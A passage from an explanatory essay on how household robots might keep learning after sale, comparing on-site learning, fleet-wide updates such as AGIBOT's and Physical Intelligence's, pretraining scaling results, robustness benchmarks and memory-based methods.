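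Mendez Mendez therefore does not separate a training phase from a test phase. In his account the robot is "perpetually attempting to help you", and it can use everything it encounters to improve what it knows. Each later chore tests that improvement. If a chore is new to the robot, the owner might demonstrate it, or the robot might try solutions and learn from the results.

The case for learning on site is strongest for changes that are peculiar to one robot or one room and that alter the movement itself, such as a motor that has lost some of its strength. Recalibration may be enough for the motor. If it isn't, somebody has to train an adapter or the full weights. Other changes after the sale can be handled without learning on site. A robot that can see a moved sofa drives round it, and if the mugs move, the robot needs a corrected note. If a new model of dishwasher sells a million units,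 a million robots have the same problem, and the manufacturer can deal with it in the next release.

Jin points out that nobody tells the robot when these changes give it a new task. A handle becomes slippery over some months, and the robot has to work out from its own history that something is different. The effects of its mistakes also persist. In most laboratory tests somebody puts the objects back after a failed attempt, but in a kitchen a bad grasp may push a glass to the back of the shelf, where it is harder to reach.

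Mendez Mendez worries about how to update a large network such as GPT-4, which reportedly cost over $100 million to train. Retraining it to include today's events would cost that much again, and fine-tuning is cheaper but makes a model forget what it learned before. He proposes building the robot from separate parts instead. One part recognizes plates, another plans the order of the steps, and others carry out single actions such as grasping. Setting the table and washing up can then share one plate detector, which improves with practice at either chore. To learn washing up, the robot adds a part for soaking a sponge and leaves the rest alone. Engineers can also write the safety-critical parts, such as obstacle avoidance, by hand.

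His group has built some of this. In *Embodied Lifelong Learning for Task and Motion Planning*, a planner breaks a request into actions, and learned models propose the exact numbers that each action needs. Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez (2025), whom Mendez Mendez thanks for their help with the essay, still held to the goal two years later. In *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, they want general-purpose robots that can "learn whole new competencies online", and they consider engineered structure critical to that goal.

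Most of the industry has since adopted single large networks instead. Mendez Mendez had conceded that these often perform better where data is plentiful, and companies now have far more data than they did in 2023. His description of how homes change still holds, but his doubts about large pretrained models look weaker now that Helix 2.5 has folded towels in homes where it had not been trained.

### Local facts and local skills

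Much of this dispute is easier to follow if we separate two things a robot might lack. A local fact is true of one place and can be stated in a sentence. A local skill is a way of moving that works in one place and that the robot can't yet perform. A rough test is whether telling a capable house guest would be enough. Once told where the mugs are, the guest can easily fetch one. But if the guest has been told that the back door sticks and still needs several tries to learn how to open it, then opening that door is a local skill.

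The first of the three arguments concerns only facts. A robot can keep facts in memory, so this argument can't justify training it on site. The case for on-site training has to rest on skills.

Some difficult skills, however, are the same at every site. Physical Intelligence says that picking up a screwdriver may be easy for a robot, but aligning it quickly with a tiny screw is much harder. The company has developed a method for refining such movements with minutes or hours of real practice. If the screws are standard, one robot could practise in the company's laboratory and every other robot could receive the result. The skill becomes local when the right movement depends on the particular site or machine, for example because a fitting is worn or the robot's wrist has some play.

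Zhang and Anwar think such dependence is common. In their essay *From Generalists to Specialists*, published in September 2025 by USC RASC, the University of Southern California's robotics centre, they write that small changes in the surroundings or the task can make even the best VLAs fail. Simulations and videos of people rarely show the exact scene or the precise movements that an unfamiliar task requires, so Zhang and Anwar want robots to start from a general model and then specialize through reinforcement learning where they work. The robots should do this by themselves, because people can't supply demonstrations and corrections for every place.

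To learn in the place where it works, a robot needs a way to tell whether it is succeeding. In a simulator, the exact position of a drawer is available, but a robot in a kitchen has only its cameras. Zhang and Anwar describe ReWiND, a system in which a second model scores the robot's progress from video. This model is trained on five demonstrations per task. Since these all succeed, the engineers also play parts of them backwards to give the model examples of progress being undone. Zhang and Anwar report that an hour of practice with these scores made policies five times better.

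They acknowledge that problems remain. A robot that practises opening a drawer needs the drawer closed again before each attempt, and they call this reset problem the "elephant in the room". They hope that robots will learn to choose tasks that undo each other, so that closing the drawer is also practice. Someone also has to keep checking how well the robot performs all its tasks as its policy changes, and testing every task each time isn't feasible.

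Jin doubts that the usual kind of reinforcement learning will be enough. Training separately for every new object or layout would leave the robot with many fixes that each apply to only one case. He wants the robot to learn something from each failure that it can reuse elsewhere, and he thinks it may learn less from ten thousand easy successes than from one failure that a person corrects.

Jin also proposes a way to measure the value of on-site learning. Evaluators would give a robot a long, unbroken stream of work and change the objects, the layout, the friction or the owner's wishes along the way without telling it. At each point they would compare the robot with the best available alternative, such as a specialist policy or a human correction. If the specialist could open a worn drawer nine times in ten and the robot four times in ten, the gap would be 0.5. If the robot learns from experience,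 the gap should shrink as the work goes on, and later changes should widen it less and for less time. Evaluators could give a frozen robot the same test, and if its gap were small from the start, on-site learning could add little. Jin knew of no robot benchmark that worked this way. Even LIBERO, which he considers highly relevant, divides the work into defined tasks.

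## The case for pooling experience across a fleet

A robot that learns only from its own home will rarely encounter unusual events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of jam happens once in 10,000 chores and a robot does ten chores a day. One robot would encounter the jam about once in three years. A fleet of 10,000 robots would encounter it ten times a day, and within a month the company would have 300 recordings to learn from.

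Advocates of fleet learning agree that a robot should keep improving after the sale, but they want the company to do the training centrally and send every robot the same new version. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), from the Chinese humanoid robot maker AGIBOT, describes an imaginary buyer who wants one robot to brew tea in the morning, make juice in the afternoon and mix cocktails at night. The robot has trained extensively in a laboratory, but in this house the counter is slightly higher, the fruit varies in shape and the cocktail shaker is transparent. AGIBOT argues that companies can hardly collect such experience in advance, whereas robots at work produce it all the time.

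### AGIBOT's update loop

The company's researchers tried this with 16 two-armed robots and a single policy for eight tasks. Four of the tasks were grocery work: restocking a shelf, putting misplaced goods back, and loading a freezer and an open cooler. The other four took three to five minutes each: brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, the technical paper, describe the following loop:

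1. The engineers start with π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that tidied unfamiliar homes, and fine-tune it on 337 hours of demonstrations of the eight tasks.
2. They train it further by reinforcement learning on about 650 hours of stored recordings. These include the demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies and 188 hours in which operators deliberately explored ways of failing.
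3. The 16 robots start work with this policy. An operator takes over when a robot needs correcting.
4. After each attempt, the robot uploads the complete recording, whether it shows a success, a failure or an intervention. A typical recording is ready for training 41 seconds later.
5. A central server trains the policy on a roughly equal mix of old and new recordings. It adjusts only the part that generates movements and leaves the part that interprets images and language alone.
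6. After every 50 training steps, the server publishes a new version, which each robot loads before its next attempt.

The robots practised for four hours, which gave about 60 hours of new recordings.

### From one mark at the end to a better movement

Each attempt gets one score, 1 for success and 0 for anything else. At 30 commands a second, making a pot of tea in five minutes takes 9,000 commands, and a poor grasp in the first minute may cause a spill in the fourth. The server has to work out which movements contributed to the success or failure.

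For this, it trains a second network, called a critic, which estimates how the attempt will end from the current situation and one second of proposed movement. Success counts for slightly less the later it comes, so training also favours speed. At the start of an attempt, success after three minutes is worth 0.58 and success after five minutes is worth 0.41.

The critic learns backwards from the end of the task. A second before the robot serves the tea, the estimate should be close to 1, and this becomes the target for the second before that. For each second of movement,

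target = reward + γ³⁰ × value of the next situation,

where γ is 0.9999 and 30 is the number of commands in a second.

The next situation is hard to value because the recordings show robots and people moving differently in similar situations, sometimes clumsily. Suppose the critic gives ten such movements scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The average, 0.55, is too low because the improved policy should stop making the clumsy movements. Using the highest score is risky because it may come from a lucky attempt or an error by the critic.

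Wang and colleagues instead train a network to predict the whole spread of scores and then take a quantile, the score that a chosen share τ of the movements do not exceed. With τ = 0.8, the value in this example is 0.8. During fleet practice, τ starts at 0.9 and drops by up to 0.3 where the predicted scores are widely spread, so the estimate is more cautious when the network's prediction is uncertain. The researchers also tried a simpler method that learns one optimistic number instead of the spread. It averaged 78% on the four long tasks, compared with 91% for the full method.

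The next step is to use the critic to improve the policy. The policy generates each second of movement by starting with random numbers and refining them in several steps into a smooth motion, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Calculating how the finished motion should change to score higher is fairly easy, but calculating how each earlier step should change is much harder, because tracing the effect back through all the steps takes a lot of computing and can become unstable.

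Wang and colleagues get round this with a method called Q-learning with adjoint matching. They keep a frozen copy of the policy from before the reinforcement learning and let it generate a motion. The method carries the critic's correction back along the frozen copy's path, so that each step gets a small correction of its own, and the new policy learns to differ from the copy by that amount. The goal is

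new probability ∝ old probability × exp(Q/λ),

where Q is the critic's score and λ, which the researchers set to 2, controls how far the policy may move. If the old policy was equally likely to make two motions with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the new one should choose the better motion 55% of the time. Small shifts like this can add up over the hundreds of motions in a pot of tea. They also help the policy keep its existing skills, but a motion that the old policy hardly ever made will remain rare.

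### What four hours of practice achieved

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained policies from the same starting point by two other methods. One was Recap, which Physical Intelligence developed for its model π∗0.6, and the other was a form of DAgger, in which the policy imitates people's corrections.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Recap | DAgger | AGIBOT, stored data only | AGIBOT, after fleet practice |
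|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking a shelf | 70% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Returning misplaced goods | 88% | 96% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Loading a freezer | 83% | 94% | 92% | 92% | 97% |
| Loading an open cooler | 95% | 95% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Brewing tea | 64% | 84% | 60% | 72% | 89% |
| Making juice | 66% | 82% | 66% | 74% | 90% |
| Mixing a cocktail | 70% | 71% | 76% | 83% | 93% |
| Packing shoes | 70% | 70% | 90% | 86% | 92% |
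| Average | 76% | 85% | 85% | 88% | 95% |

The last two columns are the best evidence for fleet practice, because they show AGIBOT's own method before and after fleet practice. The average for the long tasks rose from 79% to 91%, while the grocery tasks had little room for improvement. The long tasks also took an average of 23.75 seconds less than with the policy trained only on demonstrations. Failed attempts were counted as taking the full time limit, so some of that reduction may come from fewer failures rather than faster work.

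The scores for the long tasks are averages over five to eight steps, with half a point for a step that needed a second try or had a small flaw. A score of 89% for tea is therefore not the share of pots the robot served. If each of six steps failed outright 11% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would serve only about half the pots without a failed step. It would serve nearly all of them without one if the lost points were mostly for second tries.

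Wang and colleagues don't state how many trials each score is based on. They varied the goods, shelves and store layouts, but report no test in a home like the one in AGIBOT's story.

### Practising one job at a time

Physical Intelligence had already trained robots on their own experience in November 2025. The company says demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method, Recap, which is simpler than AGIBOT's. The robots attempt a task, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes step in to correct the robot. A critic learns to predict how much longer the robot needs to finish. Each movement gets the text label "Advantage: positive" if it turns out well enough by the critic's estimate, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise.

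The policy then trains on all the recordings and their labels. When the robot works, the software always supplies the positive label so that the policy produces the kind of movement that went well. Recap also labels every human correction as positive, assuming that experts correct the robot well. Amin and colleagues concede that even experts are inconsistent and that interrupting the robot disturbs the task. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own practice to refine details such as speed.

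Four robots made 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts in each of two rounds, without any corrections, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50%. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions. Output fell after the first round, but after the second it was double the starting level. On espresso and mixed laundry, the robots more than doubled their output and failed about half as often. Physical Intelligence also ran one robot making espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

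π∗0.6 shares AGIBOT's central training but not its single policy for everything. Engineers trained a separate specialist for each job, and they began every round from the original pretrained model to stop errors from building up. Because the rounds are separate, a company could test each version before any robot used it.

Physical Intelligence has since included data from working robots in pretraining. In 2026 it tested versions of its π0.6 model, trained with and without recordings from its partner company Weave, on folding full loads of laundry. Physical Intelligence reported that with Weave's data, the robot missed 42% fewer grasps and needed 50% fewer interventions. A firm that ships frozen models could also add such data before each release, so fleet learning and pretraining may differ mainly in how often new versions come out.

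### Does a bigger fleet learn more?

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports an experiment with up to 96 AGIBOT robots. Engineers first used demonstrations and corrections to train a policy for each of five tasks. The robots then learned only from their own attempts, while operators marked the results and put the objects back.

When a robot failed, software took roughly the last three seconds before the failure and searched the fleet's successful recordings for the most similar moments. Those moments then appeared more often in training, so the policy could learn from one robot's success how to avoid another's failure. When packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the policy succeeded in 79.2% of trials before the robots began learning from their own attempts. After training with 16 robots, its success rate rose to 86.7% with the search but fell to 64.2% without it, when the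 policy copied the fleet's successes indiscriminately.

With 96 robots, the success rate for packing phones rose to 98.3%, measured in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no data. People steering the robots by remote control succeeded 75% of the time. The study's version of Recap also reached only 75%, but it ran for a single round, and Physical Intelligence's own box-folding robots had become slower after their first round.

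Training on small fleets sometimes made policies worse. With eight robots, the policy ended up worse than its starting point at packing phones and assembling a stool. In the earlier stage of training, corrections from one robot could also leave a policy worse on the three harder tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone. The researchers suggest that the policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

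This is weaker evidence against letting each robot learn by itself than it first appears, because the researchers always tested on other robots. A policy that had adapted too closely to one robot's table might still have done very well at that table, which is all an owner would want from on-site learning. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of robots from that of the amount of data, because every robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots produced about six times as much as 16.

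In one working day, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, and somebody had to grade each one and reset the scene. A household resets some scenes anyway, since the bed is unmade again every morning. But owners may tire of grading their robot's chores, and when it spills the tea, they also have to clean up.

### Recordings that leave the home

To learn from homes, a fleet has to send data from them to the company. AGIBOT's robots upload full recordings of every attempt from three cameras, one on the head and one on each wrist. In a kitchen, these cameras could also record children, letters on the counter and anyone who walks past.

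A recording of one phone-packing attempt in *Learning from Fleet Experience* takes up 1.58 gigabytes. Uploading it over a home connection at, say, 20 megabits a second would take more than ten minutes. The recording is about the size of the uncompressed images, so ordinary video compression would shrink it a great deal. The robots in that study also ran their policy on a server, so they had to send images continuously while they worked. A robot like NEO, which runs its policy on board, needs to upload recordings only for training.

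Deleting a video from a robot's own memory removes its effect. But once a company has used the video to train the weights its robots share, deleting the file doesn't change those weights. The surest way to remove the video's influence is to retrain without it, and a company is unlikely to do that every time a customer withdraws consent.

Companies can reduce the exposure by blurring faces on the robot or by asking before they upload a recording of a chore. They could also collect all their data at their own test sites instead of in customers' homes, but they would then miss many of the rare cases that make a large fleet useful. In federated learning, each robot trains on its own recordings and sends only the resulting changes in its weights. The images stay in the home, but the weight changes can still reveal something about them, and a household robot may not have enough memory for the training.

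The search for similar moments needs only a few seconds from before each failure, and the successful recordings can come from a different place. As a compromise, robots in homes could send short clips of failures, and robots at the company's own sites could supply the successes. This might work for a common type of drawer, but not for one that the company can't reproduce.

### When the new version is worse

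Fleet learning also spreads mistakes. Suppose that each update has a 1% chance of making a robot unsafe near a stove. If 10,000 robots each trained separately, about 100 would become unsafe. If they all received the same update, there would be a 99% chance that none did and a 1% chance that all 10,000 did. The average is the same, but a bad shared update would put every home in danger at once. Thorough testing can reduce that 1%, and it is as practical for a shared update as for a frozen model.

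This works only if the company waits for the test results before releasing a new version. In AGIBOT's system, a new version typically reached the robots 38 seconds after the server published it, and Wang and colleagues describe no test in between. They also acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety. This may be acceptable for 16 robots with operators standing by, but a family at home has no operator. Companies can release a version to a few robots first and keep the old one ready, but this makes updates much slower.

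Updates can make robots worse in practice. Performance dropped after Physical Intelligence's first round of box folding and after training with eight robots. Updating less often does not necessarily slow learning. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots that received a new policy every 500 training steps reached 86.7% at packing phones, compared with 75% for those that received one every 100 steps. Robots updated every 1,500 steps reached 80%, which was still better than updating every 100.

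### One worn drawer in a shared model

Pooling helps most with problems that many homes share. If one home in 10,000 has a drawer that opens only when someone lifts the front, that home's recordings will make up about 0.01% of the data. A straight pull works on nearly every other drawer that looks like it, so a robot using the shared model will keep pulling this one straight too.

Yet many drawers jam. A model trained on a fleet's experience could learn to try lifting whenever a pull fails, and the robot would then open this drawer on the second attempt. It would still make the same useless first pull every day. A note about this drawer in the robot's own memory, "lift, then pull", could prevent that. Companies have begun to add memory to their models, but not yet this kind. Physical Intelligence announced a memory system in March 2026 for tasks that last more than ten minutes, whereas a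 household robot would have to remember the drawer for years.

A written note should also keep working after an update, as long as the new version still follows such instructions, but an adapter might not. An adapter adds BA to the shared weights W, and B and A were trained to correct that particular W. When the company replaces W with new weights W′, the robot computes with W′ + BA, a combination that nobody has trained or tested. The company would have to retrain each home's adapter after every release, using recordings kept on the robot, and then test thousands of different policies again. Keeping the local part in notes and recordings is much simpler for a company that wants to test one version for everybody. However, a home that needs its own movement, which neither a note nor the rest of the fleet can supply, would then have to do without it.

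## Which edge cases pretraining misses, and which a robot could learn on site

The number of homes where a robot would lack a movement it needs depends on the kinds of edge cases found in homes. Edge cases differ in how often and where they recur, which largely determines whether a robot can learn from them during pretraining or on site.

On-site learning is well suited to quirks that are rare across homes but frequent in one, such as a worn drawer that has to be lifted as it is pulled. Perhaps one home in 5,000 has such a drawer, but the robot that works there faces it several times a day. Within a month, that robot could have more practice at the motion than a training set from other homes is likely to contain.

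Some edge cases are rare in any one home but can happen in most homes. For example, a tea towel might get caught in the dishwasher door once every few years. Fleet learning suits these cases because a large fleet encounters them every day.

Some hazards are one-off, such as a child stepping into the path of a robot carrying a hot pan. A robot should not learn to handle these from experience, because its first failure could injure the child, and what it learned might not apply when the next child comes from another direction. Engineers have to design a safeguard in advance. For example, the robot can slow down when a sensor detects a nearby obstacle, without having to recognize the obstacle as a child. Limits on the robot's speed, force, distance from obstacles and working area make up a safety envelope, which works outside the learned policy.

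Some local quirks, such as a sticking knob on a gas hob, are unsafe for a robot to learn to handle by trial and error.

### How many homes are enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a peculiarity exists in one home in 5,000 and a company records training data in n homes chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them has the peculiarity is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ.

For 500 homes, this chance is 9.5%. The company would need about 15,000 homes to raise it to 95%. If a customer's home has 20 such peculiarities, about 18 of them will be new to a model trained on 500 homes.

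Few laboratories could record 15,000 homes, but Figure might be able to. Its Index dataset covers 116 environments in every 1,000 hours, so 15,000 environments would take about 129,000 hours. Figure could receive that much footage in three days at the upload rate it first announced, if no environment appears twice. But the person filming would also have to open the unusual drawer, and a single clip of it may hardly affect the model's weights.

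A model can also handle a peculiarity it has never seen. For example, a robot can work a tap that turns the wrong way by trying the other direction when no water comes. If the model handles 90% of the 18 unseen peculiarities, about two remain, and the owner can probably tolerate them or write a note. At 50%, nine remain. At 99%, about five homes in six would have none left. The dispute over edge cases is mostly about how high this percentage is and whether more training raises it.

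### Changing one detail at a time

The closest measurements of what pretraining misses come from simulated tests in which researchers change one detail of a task that a robot already knows. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, changing the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction or the noise in the images. Modest changes to the camera or the starting pose cut success from 95% to below 30%.

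Newer models do much better. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), Wang, Rao and colleagues ran the same test on six released models, including π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. The Chinese company iFLYTEK published results for its own model in the *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026). The table compares these results with those Fei and colleagues reported for π0, the predecessor of π0.5.

| What changed | π0 | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | iFLYTEK |
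|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 14% | 64% | 71% | 85% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6% | 38% | 75% | 86% |
| Object layout | 69% | 75% | 86% | 91% |
| Image noise | 79% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| Background | 81% | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Lighting | 85% | 95% | 97% | 98% |

The figures come from separate test runs, so small differences between models mean little. iFLYTEK reports 89.6% overall, including changes of wording. None of the test's changes makes an object heavier, stiffer or more slippery, so a robot could pass the whole test and still jam the worn drawer.

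In homes, several things can also change at once. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes harmed performance more than their separate effects would predict. They also found that some of the older models had memorized where to reach. When they changed the instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

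LIBERO-PRO is a related but harder test. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to check whether a larger image-and-text model makes a policy more robust. They built policies on models with 2 billion to 552 billion weights and trained them all on the same demonstrations. The policy with the largest model succeeded in 96.1% of the standard tasks but only 45.1% of the altered ones. No policy with a smaller model exceeded 31.3% on the altered tasks. Size evidently helps, but the policies had no earlier training on robot movements, so we can infer little from this result about what broad robot data would add.

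Tests on real robots are rarer, and their results under changed lighting are less encouraging. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) tested a robot under several colours of light, with 25 trials of each task. The best method succeeded 48% and 68% of the time on the two tasks where performance fell most, both of which required the robot to pick out particular blocks.

### More data, a better design or a memory

More varied training has reduced some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues trained one model on over 20,000 recordings with altered scenes, and its success with new camera viewpoints rose from 56% to 93%. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 58% to 95%, and attributes the original weakness to a lack of variety in pretraining. A different design can also help. When researchers moved the cameras in another simulator, π0.5 lost 16 percentage points, while the model they had designed for changing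 camera positions, in *VersaCamVLA* (2026), lost 0.8. A manufacturer can make both kinds of improvement before shipping a robot.

Training on the same varied recordings fixed the camera problem but helped much less with changes in the robot's starting pose, where success rose only from 22% to 30%. The higher scores of π0.5 and iFLYTEK's model show that a frozen model can do better.

Memory can make up for some of what pretraining missed. *AgenticRoboRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of running a frozen VLA on LIBERO-PRO tasks in which objects had swapped places or the instruction named a new target. The VLA alone succeeded 50.0% of the time. Success rose to 57.9% when a language model with 27 billion weights directed it, and to 74.0% with a memory of what had worked in earlier attempts. With a smaller language model that had no extra training, success fell to 18.1%,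 so the directing model has to be competent. The memory improved results without changing the VLA's weights, much as spoken guidance did with the air fryer.

A recorded demonstration is less useful if objects have moved since it was made. *StellaVLA* (2026) describes a policy that takes a demonstration as input and beat a comparison model by 10.1 points on LIBERO-Plus overall. Its lead was only 0.1 points when the object layout changed, because the positions in the demonstration no longer matched the scene. A recording of a worn drawer should remain fairly useful, since the drawer stays in the same place.

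A robot can learn a narrow job quickly by training its model's weights on site. In *ExpReS-VLA*, Syed, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) adapted a pretrained model to a robot arm's tasks with 12 demonstrations and 31 seconds of computing. The adapted model succeeded 98% of the time with backgrounds and objects that were not in the demonstrations, compared with 32% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, these results come from only 150 trials in total, and the method assumes that the camera, lighting and layout stay the same, which is easier to ensure at a workbench than in a family kitchen.

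### Does the remainder shrink?

Supporters of frozen models can point to several studies in which performance in new places improves steadily with more data. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers taught robots to pour water and to put a computer mouse on its pad, using recordings from up to 32 places with a different object in each. They tested the policies in eight new places and found that the gap to a perfect score of 1 followed a power law,

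1 − score ≈ b × X⁻ᵃ,

where X is the number of pairs of place and object, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. With 32 pairs, the mouse policy scored 0.93. The researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. Together these numbers imply that a is about 0.5, so it takes four times as many pairs to halve the gap. On the same curve, a score of 0.999 would take roughly 95,000.

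Those predictions assume that the gap keeps shrinking towards zero. The researchers recognized that it might level off, but they couldn't estimate a floor from six data points. If the floor is well above zero, data from other homes will never teach the robot the rest, which will have to be handled on site.

In larger experiments, failure rates haven't yet levelled off as the data grows. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, reports tests of a robot on four tidying and packing tasks in unfamiliar places. The robot succeeded 26% of the time without pretraining on movements, 53% with 2,500 hours of recordings and 75% with 20,000. The last doubling of the data cut failures by about a fifth, from 31% to 25%. If every further doubling cut failures by the same fraction, reaching 95% success would take between seven and eight more doublings, to about 3.6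 million hours. Figure's contributors upload that many hours of video in less than three months, but an hour of ordinary video may be less useful than an hour of Xiaomi's recordings, which people made with handheld robot grippers.

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that success in unfamiliar scenes rose with the logarithm of the hours of first-person video used in pretraining, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours would help as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, with a tenth as much additional video.

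The kind of data also matters. *HumanScale* (2026) compares first-person video with recordings from robots in laboratories. On unfamiliar tasks, the error in predicted movements kept falling as the researchers added video, but it stayed almost flat with robot recordings, even at 5,000 hours. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) reports that adding demonstrations in the same simulated worlds soon stopped improving cup stacking, while adding more worlds continued to help. Corrections collected from the robot's own failures also raised the success rate above the plateau. A company that collects more of the same data could therefore mistake a lack of variety in that data for a limit of pretraining.

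None of these curves measures performance on a case like the worn drawer. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats the range of places a robot can work in and the precision of its movements as largely separate problems, and notes that a robot can work in many places while its manipulation data still limits its precision. Local quirks that need a new movement often involve precision or force. There is also no comparable curve for robots that learn after deployment. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly cover gains made before deployment or within a single attempt, not the gradual buildup of lasting skills.

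### Counting surprises

Developers of driverless cars have long struggled with rare events. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that it may be impossible to make a car acceptably safe by driving it, waiting for failures and fixing each one. He was worried about a heavy tail of different surprises, each very rare but so numerous that together they happen quite often.

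In a hypothetical example, two robot fleets each meet a surprise about once every 1,000 hours. The first fleet's surprises come in ten kinds and the second's in 100,000, all equally likely. After a million hours, each fleet has logged about 1,000 surprises, and engineers then fix every kind they saw. The first fleet has almost no surprises left, but in the second the fixes remove only about 1% of the kinds, so surprises arrive nearly as often as before.

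Koopman concluded that a car also needs to detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them. But designed safeguards have edge cases too. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then started to pull over, which is normally sensible after a collision, and the car dragged her about six metres.

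A company can estimate how many surprises it has yet to see from its log of interventions. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all cases seen.

If a log of 10,000 interventions contains 400 kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next intervention will be of a new kind is about 4%. This is because an intervention picked at random from the log has a 400 in 10,000 chance of being the only one of its kind. For the two invented fleets, the estimate would be close to 0% and 99%, so the engineers could tell which problem they had.

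The estimate assumes that future cases resemble past ones, which would not hold if a new kind of dishwasher came out. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort their cases. New kinds of jam will look rare if they log every jam as "drawer stuck", but common if they also record which runner is worn. The estimate doesn't account for harm either, so a crooked duvet counts as much as a burn.

When someone has to intervene with a home robot, it would be useful to check whether the same problem has happened before in that home and whether it has happened in others. A problem that recurs in one home and nowhere else is a local quirk. One that is new to the home but has occurred elsewhere in the fleet is a rare case that homes share. If it is new to the whole fleet, no robot has had a chance to learn it, and the owner has to rely on the model's general ability and the robot's safety limits.

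Supporters of frozen models would have to reconsider if a company trained its model on ten times as many homes, but owners still had to help their robots with the same few drawers and doors, even after leaving notes. The case for training on site would be weaker if interventions seldom recurred in the same home, or if a note or the next release fixed most of the recurring problems.

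## What on-site learning gains and costs in homes, warehouses and farms

A robot that keeps failing at the same drawer, even after the owner has left it a note, could learn about its workplace in several other ways. Giving it a map of the home takes little of anyone's time and doesn't change its weights. Practising by reinforcement learning can take days, and the robot will drop things while it practises. Researchers have tested these methods on different robots and tasks, so we can't rank them by success rate, but we can compare how much time they take and what side effects they have.

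### Maps and stored movements

The company Sunday gives its home robot, Memo, a 3D map of the home. Sunday also supplied maps while training its model, ACT-1, so the model learned to read a layout instead of memorizing particular homes. RoboHorizon's *Sunday AI Skips Robot Puppets, Teaches Chores by Hand* (2025) reports that Sunday took Memo to six unfamiliar Airbnbs, where it had to clear the table and load the dishwasher. Memo used each home's map to find the right places.

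Sunday says ACT-1 works in new homes with "zero environment-specific training". That may be true of the model's weights, but Memo still needs a map of each home. Someone, or the robot itself, has to scan the home once, and again if the owners remodel the kitchen. The map records where the dishwasher is, but not how it handles, such as whether its lower rack sticks.

Skylark Labs, a company that develops AI for defence and rescue work, stores movements instead. In Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026), *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, the robot starts with one demonstration of each task. It saves the path of its hand along with a few 3D points on the object, such as the corners of a handle. When it meets a similar object in a different position, the software looks for the shift and rotation T that best lays the saved points a₁, a₂, … over the matching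 points b₁, b₂, … that the cameras now see. In its simplest form, it chooses T to minimize

Σ wᵢ |T(aᵢ) − bᵢ|²,

where the weighting wᵢ is larger for points that matter more to the task. The software then applies T to the whole path. If the handle is ten centimetres further left and tilted by 15 degrees, the path shifts and tilts with it.

Before the robot moves, the software checks the new path for collisions. Afterwards, the robot's sensors check whether the movement worked, for instance whether the grasp held. If it worked in a situation that the saved movements barely cover, the robot saves it as a new example. Nobody has to label the example, and the policy's weights stay fixed.

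Singh and colleagues tested this on an arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a drone and an off-road vehicle, with changes to viewpoint, lighting and the position of objects. After the machines had saved their own successes, their success rate on single skills rose from 74.0% to 87.9%, but their average success rate on whole tasks rose only from 65.8% to 68.0%.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Each task contains two to four skills, and if the skills succeeded independently, success on a three-skill task would have risen from about 41% to 68%. Singh and colleagues say the two figures measure different things, so one can't be calculated from the other. Owners want a finished task, so the smaller gain is the better guide.

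A gain of two points on one machine could be luck, because the arm made about 600 attempts, which leaves a margin of error of nearly four points either way. But all five machines improved, which would happen only about one time in 32 if the method had no effect. Training an adapter on the same changed conditions made an older Physical Intelligence model, π0, lose between 4.8 and 6.6 points on the five machines.

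The robot uses its own sensors to detect success, so it can save a bad movement as a success and repeat it later. Singh and colleagues have not yet measured how often this happens. The method also can't produce a new kind of movement by itself. It would work for a drawer with an oddly placed handle, but someone would have to demonstrate how to open a drawer that needs lifting first.

### Four tries at a piece of fruit

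A robot that saves only its successes can't learn from its failures. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a frozen policy a running memory of its recent attempts, including the failures, each followed by a score of 1 or 0.

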